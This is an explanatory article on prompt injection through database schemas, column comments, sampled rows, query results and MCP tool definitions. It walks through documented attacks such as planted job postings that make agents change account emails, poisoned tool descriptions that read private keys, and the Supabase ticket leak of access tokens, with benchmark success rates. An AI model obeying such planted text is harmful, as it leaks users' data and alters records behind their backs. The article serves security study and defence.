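# Prompt injection through database schemas, stored records and shared files

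## How text from a database or file enters an agent's prompt

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model, in which the attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the user or the developer. The best-known cases involve chat windows and web pages, but companies now also connect models to their own databases and document stores, so that staff can ask about last month's sales in ordinary language. Those stores hold a lot of untrusted text, which someone without authority over the software could have written or altered, such as product descriptions, customer messages, notes on a database column and shared documents. When the model reads this text, it can treat it as an instruction.

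A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text it predicts from is called its context. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query or a file search. For each tool, the developer adds a tool definition to the context, which gives the tool's name, what it does and the parameters it takes. When the model's output names a tool and fills in its parameters, the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the context.

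An agent is a model that can call tools and act on the results. A data agent answers analytical questions by querying databases, running code and reading files. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. If a firm installs database, file and email connectors from three different publishers, the tool definitions of all three enter the same context, and those definitions can also carry instructions.

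### One question through a text-to-SQL agent

Text-to-SQL is the translation of a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, a database language. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) examines the version included in LangChain, a popular programming framework for applications that use language models. It starts from a template, a fixed text with gaps for the database schema, the user's question and the maximum number of results. The opening lines tell the model that it is an expert in the PostgreSQL database system and set some rules for queries. The template ends with fields for the question, query, result and answer, which the model is to complete.

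The framework fills the gaps and sends the page to the model, which continues it by writing a query. The framework then stops the model, which would otherwise continue and invent a query result. It runs the query on the database, pastes the rows into the page as text, and sends the longer page back. The model then completes the last field, the answer, using a page that now includes text from the database.

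Schema metadata is all the text that describes a database's structure: table and column names, data types, comments and catalogue descriptions. Developers often add sampled rows to the schema metadata in a prompt. These are a few stored records that show the model what a table contains. They help because a column name alone does not show, for example, whether a query about American students needs the value "USA" or "The United States of America", as Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023) point out in *How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL*. In their tests, three example values per column raised the share of correct queries from 73.1 to 75.7 per cent for Codex, an OpenAI model of the time. This modest gain explains why stored records are often in the context before anyone has queried them.

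In newer designs, the model controls more of the sequence. LangChain's current tutorial, *Build a SQL agent*, gives the model four tools, which list the tables, fetch the schema of chosen tables, check a query and run it. The tutorial shows a full run on a sample database for a digital media store, in which the model has to find which genre has the longest tracks on average. The model lists eleven tables and fetches the schemas of two. The tool returns the statements that created those tables, with three rows from each. The model writes a query, checks it with another call to the model, runs it, receives five rows and answers. If a query fails, the error message also enters the context and the model tries again.

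The older design, which LangChain calls a chain, runs a single query per question, so text in the result arrives after the query has run and can distort only the answer. An agent may run several queries. The first result is in the context when the model writes the second query, so a sentence in a stored record can affect what the agent looks up or does next.

### A shop's database, and who wrote each part of the prompt

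Suppose an online shop sells garden tools. Its database has a products table, where suppliers describe their own goods through a web form, and an orders table, which holds customers' email addresses and a revenue column. An engineer has added a comment to the revenue column explaining what the figures mean. Most of the staff can edit a shared file of the company's business definitions. An employee asks the shop's data agent, "Which garden tools sold best last quarter, and what are they for?"

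By the time the model writes its answer, its context looks roughly like this.

| Part of the context | Text, in short form | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | "Answer questions about the shop's data. Only read; never change a record." | The developer |
| Tool definitions | List tables; fetch a schema; run a query; open a shared file | The developer, or the publisher of an MCP connector |
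| Question | "Which garden tools sold best last quarter, and what are they for?" | The employee |
| Shared file | "Best-selling: highest net revenue, not most units." | Whoever last edited the file |
| Schema of orders | order_id, product_id, customer_email, ordered_on, revenue; comment on revenue: "Euros, after refunds" | An engineer, or anyone else with the right to alter the table |
| Schema of products, with sampled rows | product_id, name, description; "Folding trowel, steel, for planting bulbs" | An engineer (the columns); suppliers (the descriptions) |
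| Query | A SELECT statement that joins the two tables and adds up revenue | The model |
| Query result | Five names, five descriptions, five totals | Suppliers (names and descriptions); the checkout system (totals) |

The agent needs nearly all of this. Without the shared file it might rank by units sold, and without the comment it might subtract refunds a second time. In the second half of the question, the employee asks for the suppliers' own words, so a developer cannot simply keep outside text away from the model.

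Data mostly loses its provenance, the record of where it came from and who wrote it, when it enters the prompt. The shop's database may store which supplier owns which product, but the query tool in the LangChain tutorial turns the database's whole reply into one string. The tutorial's schema tool does the same with column definitions and sampled rows. Only their subject matter then distinguishes a supplier's sentence from an engineer's column name.

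Model formats do label each block of text with a broad role, such as developer, user or tool output, and developers train models to give instructions in tool output no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that several models infer the source of a text largely from how it sounds. They internally represent a passage written in the style of a user's request as the user's, even when its label marks it as tool output. The shop has a further problem that better training on labels would not solve. The engineer's comment and the supplier's description both come through tools, so they carry the same label, although the shop has good reason to trust one more than the other.

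### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types the malicious instructions into the chat. Pedro and colleagues added rules to the LangChain template that forbade the model to change the database, then overrode those rules with crafted questions to the chatbot. The attack succeeded in all 30 runs, with both the chain and the agent. The model was a GPT-3.5 version from March 2023, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often the attack works on current systems.

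In an indirect injection, the attacker writes somewhere the agent will later read. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. They noted that researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. They planted instructions in material that an application would probably retrieve, and showed that these instructions affected Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. Text invisible to human visitors influenced Bing Chat when a user had the web page containing it open beside the chat. They also listed personal files and documentation that a model searches on a user's behalf as possible carriers, which are similar to the shop's shared file.

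The shop's suppliers have no access to the data agent, but one of them can still use a product description to instruct whatever software reads it to recommend that product or include customers' addresses in its answer. The instruction stays in the table until an employee asks a question that retrieves the row. The agent is then working with the employee's permissions, and the employee, who has done nothing unusual, receives the altered answer. A direct attacker would have to reach the chat window, where the company can check identities and log who typed what.

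### Jailbreaking and poisoned training data

Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters that a model's maker has built into the model. Simon Willison, the software developer who popularised the term prompt injection in 2022, distinguishes it from jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his test, which is that an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted and untrusted strings. The US standards institute NIST has classed jailbreaking as direct prompt injection, which Willison calls a misclassification in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*. His distinction is useful for stored text because injected text can be harmless by the standards of a safety filter. A supplier's sentence that moves one trowel to the top of a list violates no safety rule of the model's maker, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests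 does little to prevent it.

Poisoning of training data happens earlier. There the attacker alters the examples from which a model learns, and the effect lodges in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and travels with every copy. Greshake and colleagues located their attack at inference time, when a finished model is answering. The weights stay as they were, and if the shop deletes the supplier's sentence the next conversation is clean, provided the agent has not copied the sentence into another record or a stored memory. They also judged injection much the cheaper attack, since it takes less technical skill and almost no control over the model. (Security writers often speak of a "poisoned record" when they mean a record with an injection in it. That has nothing to do with training.)

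### Why escaping stops SQL injection and fails here

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. Suppose a site builds its database command by pasting a visitor's entry between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the quoted text early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. One remedy is escaping, in which the site puts a marker in front of each special character so that the database reads it as an ordinary character. Atomic Object's *Your AI “Guardrails” Are Just Suggestions*, a post from a software consultancy, rates escaping somewhat better than filtering out dangerous keywords. The more reliable remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's entry separately, so the database never interprets the entry as a command.

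Both remedies depend on SQL having a grammar. A short, known list of characters can end a string, and the database applies the same rules every time. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that this reasoning doesn't carry over to language models, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and makes no distinction between data and instructions. No character in a prompt marks a switch from data to instructions, so a developer has nothing to escape. A plain English instruction and a harmless product description can both consist of letters, spaces and a full stop.

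Escaping preserves the injection. It lets the supplier's web form store the description exactly as the supplier typed it without damaging the database, so the agent later reads the injected sentence word for word.

Parameterised queries run into a different problem in text-to-SQL, because the model writes the whole statement. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out that an attacker's message need not contain any SQL. Pedro and colleagues had already shown this by asking their chatbot, in plain English, to change another user's phone number. The model produced the UPDATE command, and the database received a well-formed command from an account with permission to run it. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) observes that assistants often hold broad database credentials, so one bad query can do a lot of damage.

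David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into using its own. He hedges the forecast ("very possible", "a good chance"), and a different architecture could overturn it because it rests on how present models work. Experiments by Ye and colleagues lend it support, since they found the boundary missing inside models that had been trained to observe one. His claim covers only the model and leaves open how much the ordinary software around it can prevent. He recommends putting most of the effort into that software.

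### What an attacker needs in order to steal data

An agent can follow a planted instruction without leaking anything. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together allow data theft: the agent can reach private data, it reads untrusted text, and it can send information out. Security writers call the last step exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker can read.

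The shop's agent meets the first condition through the email addresses in the orders table and the second through the suppliers' descriptions. Whether it meets the third depends on details that few people would think of as security settings. An email tool is an obvious way to send data out, but a chat window that displays images can also do it. The model writes an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains customers' data, the window requests the image, and the server records the address. A link containing the data also works if the employee clicks on it.

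An agent can also acquire the missing condition later. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging people to combine tools from different sources, so an agent that was safe from data theft may become vulnerable when someone adds an email connector. Sometimes a single connector provides all the conditions. GitHub's official MCP server could read both private code repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could open pull requests that might expose the private material. Willison reports that vendors who fixed such flaws in their own products usually did so by blocking the route through which data could leave, which stops the theft even though the model still follows the planted text.

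The three conditions cover only data theft. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, his running series on the subject, acknowledges that they leave out other, sometimes worse harms, such as an agent altering records. A supplier who only wants the agent to praise a trowel, or to leave a rival's trowel out of the list, needs just one row in the products table and an employee who believes the answer. This attack requires neither private data nor a way to send anything out.

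## Instructions in table comments, column names and tool definitions

An instruction planted in a column comment can reach the agent far more often than one planted in a product description, which has no effect until a question retrieves that row. An agent normally reads the schema metadata before writing its first query, and reads it again in each new session, including those with other employees. In the shop, the comment on the revenue column can enter the context whenever someone asks about sales, whichever products the answer concerns.

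Metadata also tends to reach the model with more authority than a row does, because developers often think of the schema as part of their own program and put it next to their standing instructions. *AgentNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-to-SQL system from JPMorganChase that adds table and column descriptions to the system prompt, where developers give the model its instructions. Training a model to distrust tool output helps little there, because the descriptions are marked as coming from the developer.

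Whether a comment reaches the model depends on the database and the tool. MySQL keeps a column's comment inside the statement that creates the table, so a schema tool that returns those statements returns the comments too. PostgreSQL sets comments in separate statements, so the same kind of tool would miss them unless the developer asked for them. Column names reach the model either way, since it needs them to write queries.

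### Who can write schema metadata

An attacker with permission to change a table can put instructions in its comments directly. In PostgreSQL, for example, only a table's owner or an administrator can set its comment. An outsider would need a stolen account or an accomplice to comment on a shop's revenue column.

Other routes don't require this right. Many import tools use the first line of a spreadsheet as the column names, so a supplier who sends in a price list chooses those names. Customer-management software lets administrators add and label custom fields, and the connectors that copy these records into a company's database can turn the labels into column names. The publisher of a shared dataset writes its table names and descriptions, and every subscriber's agent may read them. Many companies also keep a data catalogue, a searchable inventory of their tables, and let many employees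 edit the descriptions because they would otherwise go unwritten.

Published threat models cover part of this list. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security study of six data agents, counts web editors and data suppliers among the outsiders who contribute to a company's data. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes a similar attacker outside databases. In that paper, an agent takes in measurements, each with a text field about its source, and a language model explains them. The attacker controls only the text field, either by breaking into the system that fills it or by registering a new data source. The paper calls this a hybrid of direct and indirect injection, because the agent's own input pipeline delivers the text and the attacker needs no separate website or document. Schema metadata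 reaches an agent in much the same way.

### How much text fits

Databases limit the length of names quite strictly and the length of comments hardly at all.

| Database | Longest table or column name | Longest comment |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL (standard build) | 63 bytes | No practical limit |
| MySQL | 64 characters | 1,024 characters on a column, 2,048 on a table |
| SQL Server | 128 characters | 7,500 bytes, as an "extended property" |

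All three database systems allow spaces and punctuation in a name enclosed in quotation marks or brackets, so a column name can be a sentence. A 63-byte name holds about ten English words, which is enough for a short command or a false claim about what a column means, but not for a cover story, a long list of steps or a forged conversation. An attacker could try to split a longer text across neighbouring column names, though it is unclear whether a model would read the pieces as one message. A MySQL column comment can hold a full paragraph.

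### Descriptions that a model writes

Bogdanov and colleagues note that text-to-SQL benchmarks come with extensive metadata that most real databases lack. Writing it by hand requires people who know both the business and the schema, so newer systems use a language model to write it.

AgentNLQ writes a description of every table and column in a database once, before anyone asks a question. A program first counts the empty and distinct values in each column, collects example values and works out which columns link the tables. A model then writes the descriptions using these findings, the schema and the company's business rules. When a question arrives, the system searches for the descriptions that match it and adds them to the system prompts of two agents, one that plans the work and one that writes SQL. If all the descriptions fit into the model's context, the system skips the search and loads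 them all, so a column's description is included even when the question is about other columns. The full set would fit for most of the databases in BIRD, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark.

*MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws more heavily on stored records. It samples 200 values at random from non-numerical columns and has a model summarise their typical format. A model then uses the enriched column information to write a description of each table, so stored text can pass through two rounds of model rewriting before the agent sees it. The system reached 76.41 per cent accuracy on BIRD's test questions, and its developers credit the richer metadata with much better column selection.

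Nobody appears to have demonstrated an attack through such a description, but the design of both systems allows one. Suppose a supplier ends a trowel's description with a remark that sounds like a note about the data, for instance that the shop leaves a rival brand out of its sales rankings. The model that writes the metadata receives the remark among its example values. It may ignore the remark as an odd value, or it may treat it as a useful fact and add "Sales rankings omit this brand" to the column's description. That sentence then appears where an engineer's comment would, reads like the machine-written text around it, and has nothing to connect it to the supplier. It remains even if the shop deletes the trowel's row, and it can influence answers to questions that would never have retrieved the trowel.

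The supplier's chances depend on the sampling. If the shop sells 5,000 products and the program draws 200 descriptions at random, a single planted row has a 4 per cent chance of being drawn. A supplier who adds the remark to 100 products has about a 98 per cent chance of getting at least one copy into the sample. The sample would still contain only four copies on average, and a model identifying typical formats may well leave them out. A person who checked each description could catch the remark, but Bogdanov and colleagues designed their metadata step to run without human intervention.

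### Harmless rewording can change the query

An attacker who can edit a description may not need to add an instruction. In *Beyond Static Rules*, Wang, Chi and colleagues (July 2026) measured how easily changes that preserve a prompt's meaning cause text-to-SQL models to answer incorrectly. They were studying reliability, not security, and used only questions that the model under test had first answered correctly. A second model reworded the column descriptions, explanations of stored values and examples for three to five columns, leaving all table and column names unchanged. A checking model then had to confirm that the right answer had not changed. If the model under test still answered correctly, the program tried again, for up to three rounds.

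Gemma-3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, initially answered 823 BIRD questions correctly. Rewording only the columns that a question needed made 51.15 per cent of those answers wrong, compared with 48.12 per cent when only irrelevant columns were reworded.

These are the worst cases a search found, and a single rewording does much less damage. The program needed about nine attempts for each distinct failure with relevant columns and about eleven with irrelevant ones. Some failures could be chance, because a model at its default settings can answer the same prompt differently. Others may come from rewordings that changed the meaning. When GPT-5.1 rechecked a sample of the changes, it agreed with the checker on 87.44 per cent of those to relevant columns and 95.62 per cent of those to irrelevant ones, so the result for irrelevant columns, which is the more surprising, is also better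 supported.

*Beyond Static Rules* counted any wrong answer as a failure, and steering a model towards one particular wrong answer is presumably harder. The finding is more troubling for people who review schema changes. A reviewer looking for suspicious commands would find nothing wrong with an accurate rewording, even though it could change the agent's SQL.

### Direct tests on schemas

Experiments on agents that read tables have focused more on cells than on column headers. *StruPhantom* (2025), an attack on such agents, planted its text only in text cells when it tested an agent that reads CSV files. It left the column headers unchanged to preserve the dataset's structure.

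*Data Agents Under Attack* is the closest to a direct test. One of its fourteen techniques hides SQL code in writable fields "such as cell contents or column comments". Its success rate ranged from 0 to 48 per cent across four open-source agents, and was 24 per cent on Google's BigQuery agent and zero on Databricks' agent. A second technique puts false facts into schema comments, description fields or analysts' notes. It was the weakest of the four misleading techniques on the open-source agents, partly because agents often never retrieved the poisoned fields. Each figure is based on 25 attempts per system and combines comments with other locations, so it doesn't measure the effect of comments alone. No published test appears to isolate an injected column name or table comment.

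### Poisoned tool definitions

Researchers have tested tool definitions much more thoroughly than table comments or column names. Tool definitions are also metadata, and under MCP the tool's publisher writes them. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs described an attack that it called tool poisoning. *Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025) reproduces the firm's example, a tool that adds two numbers. Its description also contained instructions for the model to read the user's private login key and a configuration file, pass their contents along in an extra parameter, and then keep the user occupied with an explanation of the mathematics. The sum would still be correct. A publisher can also show a clean description while a developer reviews the tool and replace it with a malicious one afterwards.

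Kosman, who works for the identity-security vendor CyberArk, extended the attack from the description to other fields. Kosman tested four variants in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. An instruction in place of a parameter's data type failed because Cursor rejected the malformed definition. An instruction in the list of required parameters influenced the model, but Cursor rejected the resulting call because it contained an unknown parameter. An instruction in an invented extra field worked. So did a definition that had a harmless description and referred to the contents of the private key only in the name of one parameter.

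In CyberArk's trials, the model responded to text in at least three kinds of field, and ordinary checks in the client stopped two of the four attacks. These results don't fully support CyberArk's conclusion that no field is safe. Kosman argues that a client with looser checks would have let those two attacks through, which is plausible, but the post tests only Cursor and gives no success rates. In a further demonstration, Kosman kept the whole tool definition clean and put the request for the key in an error message. The model tried to comply, and a reviewer who read only the definition would have missed the attack.

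Two weeks earlier, *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* (Pearcy, 2025) had shown that parameter names alone can get a model to disclose information. Pearcy works for HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI systems. The experiment used Anthropic's Claude desktop application with Sonnet 3.7 and, again, a tool that adds numbers. Pearcy gave the tool parameters that the addition never used and named each one after the information it was meant to collect. The model filled these in with the list of installed tools, the inputs and outputs of earlier tool calls, the conversation so far and the system prompt, all of which the tool's code could then send to an outside server. The extracted system prompt closely resembled versions that were already public, so the model had probably not invented it. Pearcy reports that the client did not always respond in the same way, and gives no success rate.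 The longest parameter name had 61 characters, just within PostgreSQL's limit for column names.

### Success rates for attacks through tools

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the missing rates in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. They describe an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, as consisting solely of instructions in tool descriptions, with test cases written by a language model. MSB also covers the other parts of a tool. They made 405 attack tools by altering copies of 304 working tools, such as one that looks up national parks, and combined these with 65 user tasks and six attack goals into 2,000 cases. The tools actually ran, and the benchmark checked the agent's workspace for the effect of each attack, such as changes to sensitive data.

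The table gives the attack success rates for the five attacks that MSB tested individually, both averaged across all ten models and for three of those models.

| Attack | Where the attacker's text stands | Average | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Tool description | 20.21% | 52.46% | 48.85% | 18.36% |
| Out-of-scope parameter | Parameter list | 76.50% | 36.25% | 98.75% | 92.50% |
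| User impersonation | Tool response that imitates the user | 45.69% | 7.54% | 0.33% | 65.57% |
| False error | Tool response that imitates an error message | 39.21% | 19.02% | 1.31% | 85.25% |
| Retrieval injection | Stored data that an honest tool returns | 20.00% | 0.00% | 30.00% | 75.00% |

The average for tool descriptions conceals large differences between models. Six of the ten carried out the injected instruction in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 49 to 67 per cent. GPT-5 obeyed nearly half of the instructions in descriptions but almost none in tool responses made to look like a user message or an error. This is probably because an MCP client puts tool names and descriptions into the system prompt, where training to ignore commands in tool output doesn't apply. DeepSeek-V3.1 shows the opposite pattern, so whether a model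 is more likely to obey instructions in metadata than in tool responses depends on the model.

A model may carry out few injected instructions because it is poor at using tools, not because it resists them. Llama 3.1 8B carried out only 4.92 per cent of the instructions in descriptions, but it also completed only about a third of the users' tasks while under attack. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so their rates are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

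The out-of-scope parameter, in which a tool requests information it doesn't need, had the highest average success rate. This confirms Pearcy's observation on a larger scale, although Zhang and colleagues' example requests the name of the language model, which is much less sensitive than a private conversation. Retrieval injection is closest to the case of the shop's supplier, because the tool is legitimate and the attacker has written only in the stored data. It never succeeded against five of the models. The rates are all multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests that each model was tested on only about 20 cases, too few for fine comparisons.

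### From tools to tables

These rates can't substitute for the missing rates on column comments, because the attacker in the tool experiments had advantages that someone who writes to a schema lacks. The model has to fill in a tool's parameters, so a parameter's name works as a request for information, whereas the model only copies a column name into a query. The attacker also owned the tool, so whatever the model put into a parameter went directly to the attacker's code. Someone who plants a comment needs another way to get the data out. The model is also more likely to see a malicious tool definition, because a client typically loads the definitions of all installed tools. An agent like the one in LangChain's tutorial fetches only the schemas it chooses, so it may not see a planted comment.

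The similarities matter more for attacks that aim to alter an answer. A comment is ordinary language that the agent reads before it acts, and in a design like AgentNLQ's it appears in the system prompt, as a tool description does. Kosman's result with unexpected fields probably applies to database schemas too. A database rejects a sentence as a column's data type, much as Cursor did, but the statement that creates a table can also contain default values and lists of permitted labels, and a model that reads the statement reads those too.

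Two of MSB's other attacks have close counterparts in a database. In one, the malicious tool has almost the same name as the real one, and in the other, its description praises the tool. An attacker who publishes a shared dataset could add a second orders table and describe it as the current version. Zhang and colleagues tested each trick only in combination with another attack. When combined with the false error, the similar name succeeded in 14.62 per cent of cases and the praise in 30.38 per cent, so the description seems to have been more effective.

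Such a decoy takes effect while the agent is still choosing where to look. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents, similarly notes that crafted tool metadata can bias the model's plan before the model has seen any tool output. A defence that has the model plan before reading the data therefore still depends on trustworthy metadata.

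## Instructions in sampled rows and query results

Outsiders can write to a table's cells much more easily than to its metadata. Suppliers, customers and job applicants fill in cells every day through web forms. It is harder for an attacker to get the agent to read a particular cell, since a table may hold millions.

A stored record can reach the context in two ways. The program may include it in the sampled rows it puts into the prompt before the model writes any SQL, or the agent's own query may return it. A sampled row has more influence once it is in the context because, like a column comment, it is there before the first query and can accompany unrelated questions. But an attacker is far more likely to get a row into a query result than into a sample.

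### How programs choose the sample

The simplest method is to take the first few rows. LangChain's schema tool fetches three rows per table without specifying an order, and the database often returns those at the start of its storage, which are usually the oldest. A new row in an established table then has almost no chance of being selected, so whoever wrote one of the oldest rows is much more likely to get text into the prompt. MySQL's standard storage engine keeps rows in order of their primary key, so editing an old row doesn't move it. If the shop's first supplier can still edit the description of product number 1, they may be able to put text into every prompt that includes the products table.

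*CodeS* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a family of open text-to-SQL models, samples values instead of rows. Its program retrieves two different non-empty values from each column, so a hundred copies of the same planted text count only once. However, some databases sort a column to find duplicates, and these will return the values that sort first. A supplier could exploit this by starting a description with a digit or a punctuation mark.

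CodeS also searches the stored values for matches with the question. It uses an index to narrow the database's values to a few hundred, then keeps those that share the longest run of characters with the question. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks how many of the clients who opened accounts at the Jesenik branch were women. CodeS finds "Jesenik" in a column unhelpfully named "a2" and adds the column and value to the prompt.

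An attacker can target a search like this. For example, a supplier who expects the staff to ask about best-selling garden tools can put those words in a description. Li and colleagues tested the accuracy of the SQL but not resistance to attack, so it is unclear how often the search would select a long planted sentence over a short, exact match.

### The arithmetic of a random sample

Suppose an attacker has planted *m* of the *N* rows in a table, and a program draws *k* rows at random without replacement. The first draw misses the planted rows with probability (*N* − *m*)/*N*. If it does, the second misses them with probability (*N* − *m* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. The product of these *k* fractions is the chance that the sample contains no planted row, and one minus the product is the chance that it contains at least one. When the chance of at least one is small, it is about *km*/*N*.

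| Rows in the table | Planted rows | Rows sampled | Chance that at least one planted row is in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 3 | 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 2.97% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 3 | 0.06% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 3 | 5.88% |
| 40 | 1 | 3 | 7.5% |

An attacker would have to write more than 20,000 of the 100,000 rows in a large table to have an even chance of getting into a sample of three, and somebody would presumably notice. Small tables are much more exposed. A shop with 100,000 orders may have only 40 suppliers, so a supplier who writes a company profile has a 7.5 per cent chance of getting it into a sample of three from the suppliers table.

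The odds also depend on how often the program samples. If it draws new rows for each question, a single planted row in 100,000 has about a 3 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 questions, and about a 50 per cent chance in 23,000. If the program draws one sample and stores it, the attacker gets only one chance, but a planted row in that sample will stay in the prompt until someone refreshes the sample.

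### Which questions bring back stored text

An attacker can often guess how a query will select rows. Pedro and colleagues give the example of a job board where a user asks for the five most recent postings. The query sorts the postings by date and returns the top five, so a new posting will be included until five newer ones displace it, however large the table is. In a shop that adds twenty products a day, a new product would remain among the five latest for about six hours, and the supplier could then submit another.

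Other common queries also rank or filter records by a value the attacker controls. A supplier can get a product into a list of the cheapest trowels by setting a low price, and a customer can get a complaint into a list of urgent ones by ticking a box on the form.

Counts and sums usually keep stored text out of the model's context. If an employee asks how many orders came in during March, the database counts the rows and returns one number. Every order could contain a planted sentence in its delivery notes, and none of those sentences would reach the model. But a query for revenue by product returns the product names along with the totals, and the maximum of a text column is stored text. An agent that can run several queries may also look at some complete rows before it writes the calculation.

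When a user asks for a summary of 200 complaints, the query has to return the complaints and the model has to read them, because SQL can't condense them into a paragraph. The same applies to questions about product descriptions, call notes or survey comments. These questions best justify using a language model, since a company could get its counts and sums from a conventional report, but they also expose the model to stored text.

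### Attacks through job postings

For their 2023 study, Pedro and colleagues built a small job board with a LangChain chatbot. Anyone could submit a posting through a web form, and the chatbot answered other users' questions about the postings. The researchers tested two indirect attacks, both of which placed text in a posting's description.

In the answer manipulation attack, the attacker planted a job posting meant to make the chatbot report that there were no jobs. When another user asked for the descriptions of the existing postings, the query returned the planted posting along with the genuine ones, and the chatbot told the user that none existed. This worked in all 30 runs with LangChain's single-query chain but in only 60 per cent of runs with the agent. In the failed runs, the agent either left out the planted posting or listed it with the rest.

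The multi-step attack aimed to take over someone's account by replacing the email address in the database with the attacker's. The planted text imitated the notes in which a LangChain agent records its progress, so that the agent appeared to have already dealt with the user's question. The text then gave the agent new instructions to change the address, answer the original question and leave out the planted posting. The agent updated the address, repeated its first query and gave the user a normal-looking list of jobs. The attack succeeded in all 30 runs. It can't work on the chain, which runs only one query.

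These runs used GPT-3.5. Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six other models, two of which were too unreliable to run the agent. Answer manipulation worked on the other four, with both the chain and the agent. The multi-step attack failed on GPT-4. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the email address, but their answers revealed the attack.

*Words Become SQL*, the 2026 magazine account, reports tests that Pedro and colleagues ran on five public applications in isolated environments. They chose applications that were demonstrably in use and built on popular frameworks, so the five are not a random sample.

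| Application | Models tested | Answer manipulation | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataherald | GPT-4 | Succeeded | Not applicable |
| Streamlit-agent-sql | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Succeeded with both | Succeeded with GPT-4 only |
| Streamlit-agent-mrkl | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Succeeded with both | Succeeded with both |
| qabot | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Succeeded with both | Succeeded with both |
| Na2SQL | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Succeeded with both | Not applicable |

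Na2SQL runs exactly one query per question, which rules out the multi-step attack, as it does in the chain. At least one of the other applications forbids write queries in its code, which also prevents an attacker from changing an address. This is presumably Dataherald, since the researchers' direct attack on write restrictions didn't apply there either. Neither restriction stops an attacker from manipulating the answer, because that requires only the query the user asked for. The query filters that Pedro and colleagues propose don't prevent this either.

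The multi-step attack had failed against GPT-4 in 2023, but here it succeeded in all three applications where it was possible. The researchers report that GPT-4 generally required more carefully written text than GPT-3.5, so the earlier failure was probably due to the particular text they had tried. They also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on 361 of their malicious prompts, and it reproduced almost half of the original attacks automatically.

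These measurements are out of date, because nobody would now choose GPT-3.5 or the original GPT-4 for a new system. The finding about one-query designs still holds for any model, because it follows from the program around the model.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase provides PostgreSQL databases to software developers and publishes an MCP server that lets an agent query them. In the summer of 2025, the security firm General Analysis demonstrated how a customer's support message could make a developer's agent disclose private data. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the firm's description of the attack. *When AI Has Root*, a post by Pomerium, which sells access controls for MCP servers, explains what each account in the demonstration could do.

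The accounts matter because the database used row-level security, which controls the rows each account may read or change. The attack went as follows.

1. The attacker, acting as a customer, files a support ticket through a public form. Row-level security allows this account only to create its own ticket and messages.
2. The attacker's message is addressed to the developer's agent. It asks the agent to read a private table of access tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
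3. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, the code editor, to list the latest support tickets. The agent connects to the database through Supabase's "service role", an account that is exempt from row-level security.
4. The agent loads the schema and reads the newest ticket. It then runs one query that reads the tokens and another that writes them into the ticket.
5. The attacker refreshes the ticket page and reads the tokens.

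The request for the latest tickets ensured that the agent would read the planted message. The agent could leak the tokens without an email tool or outside server by writing them to a table the attacker could read. Willison points out that a single connector therefore provided all three conditions for data theft, and that a read-only connection would have blocked this route. A human support worker who opened the same ticket could not have leaked the tokens, because their account had no access to them.

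The planted message named both the agent and the table. A real outsider would have to guess these details, so the attack would be somewhat harder than in the demonstration. But not knowing the table's name may not be much of an obstacle, because the agent has already loaded the schema and could search it for anything resembling a password or token.

In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), Supabase replied that nobody had reported a customer's data leaking through MCP, and that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains fully enforced. General Analysis had written that the service role "bypasses all row-level security". Both descriptions of row-level security are accurate. The database applied its rules correctly, but those rules exempt the service role, so they did not restrain an agent that used it. The dispute is about whether the fault lay with Supabase's product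 or with a developer who gave an agent that much access.

In its post, Supabase admits that the author's first reaction was to argue about the set-up, before recognising that many people who build software with AI now work directly on live databases. Supabase also concedes that the warnings it had added to query results reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

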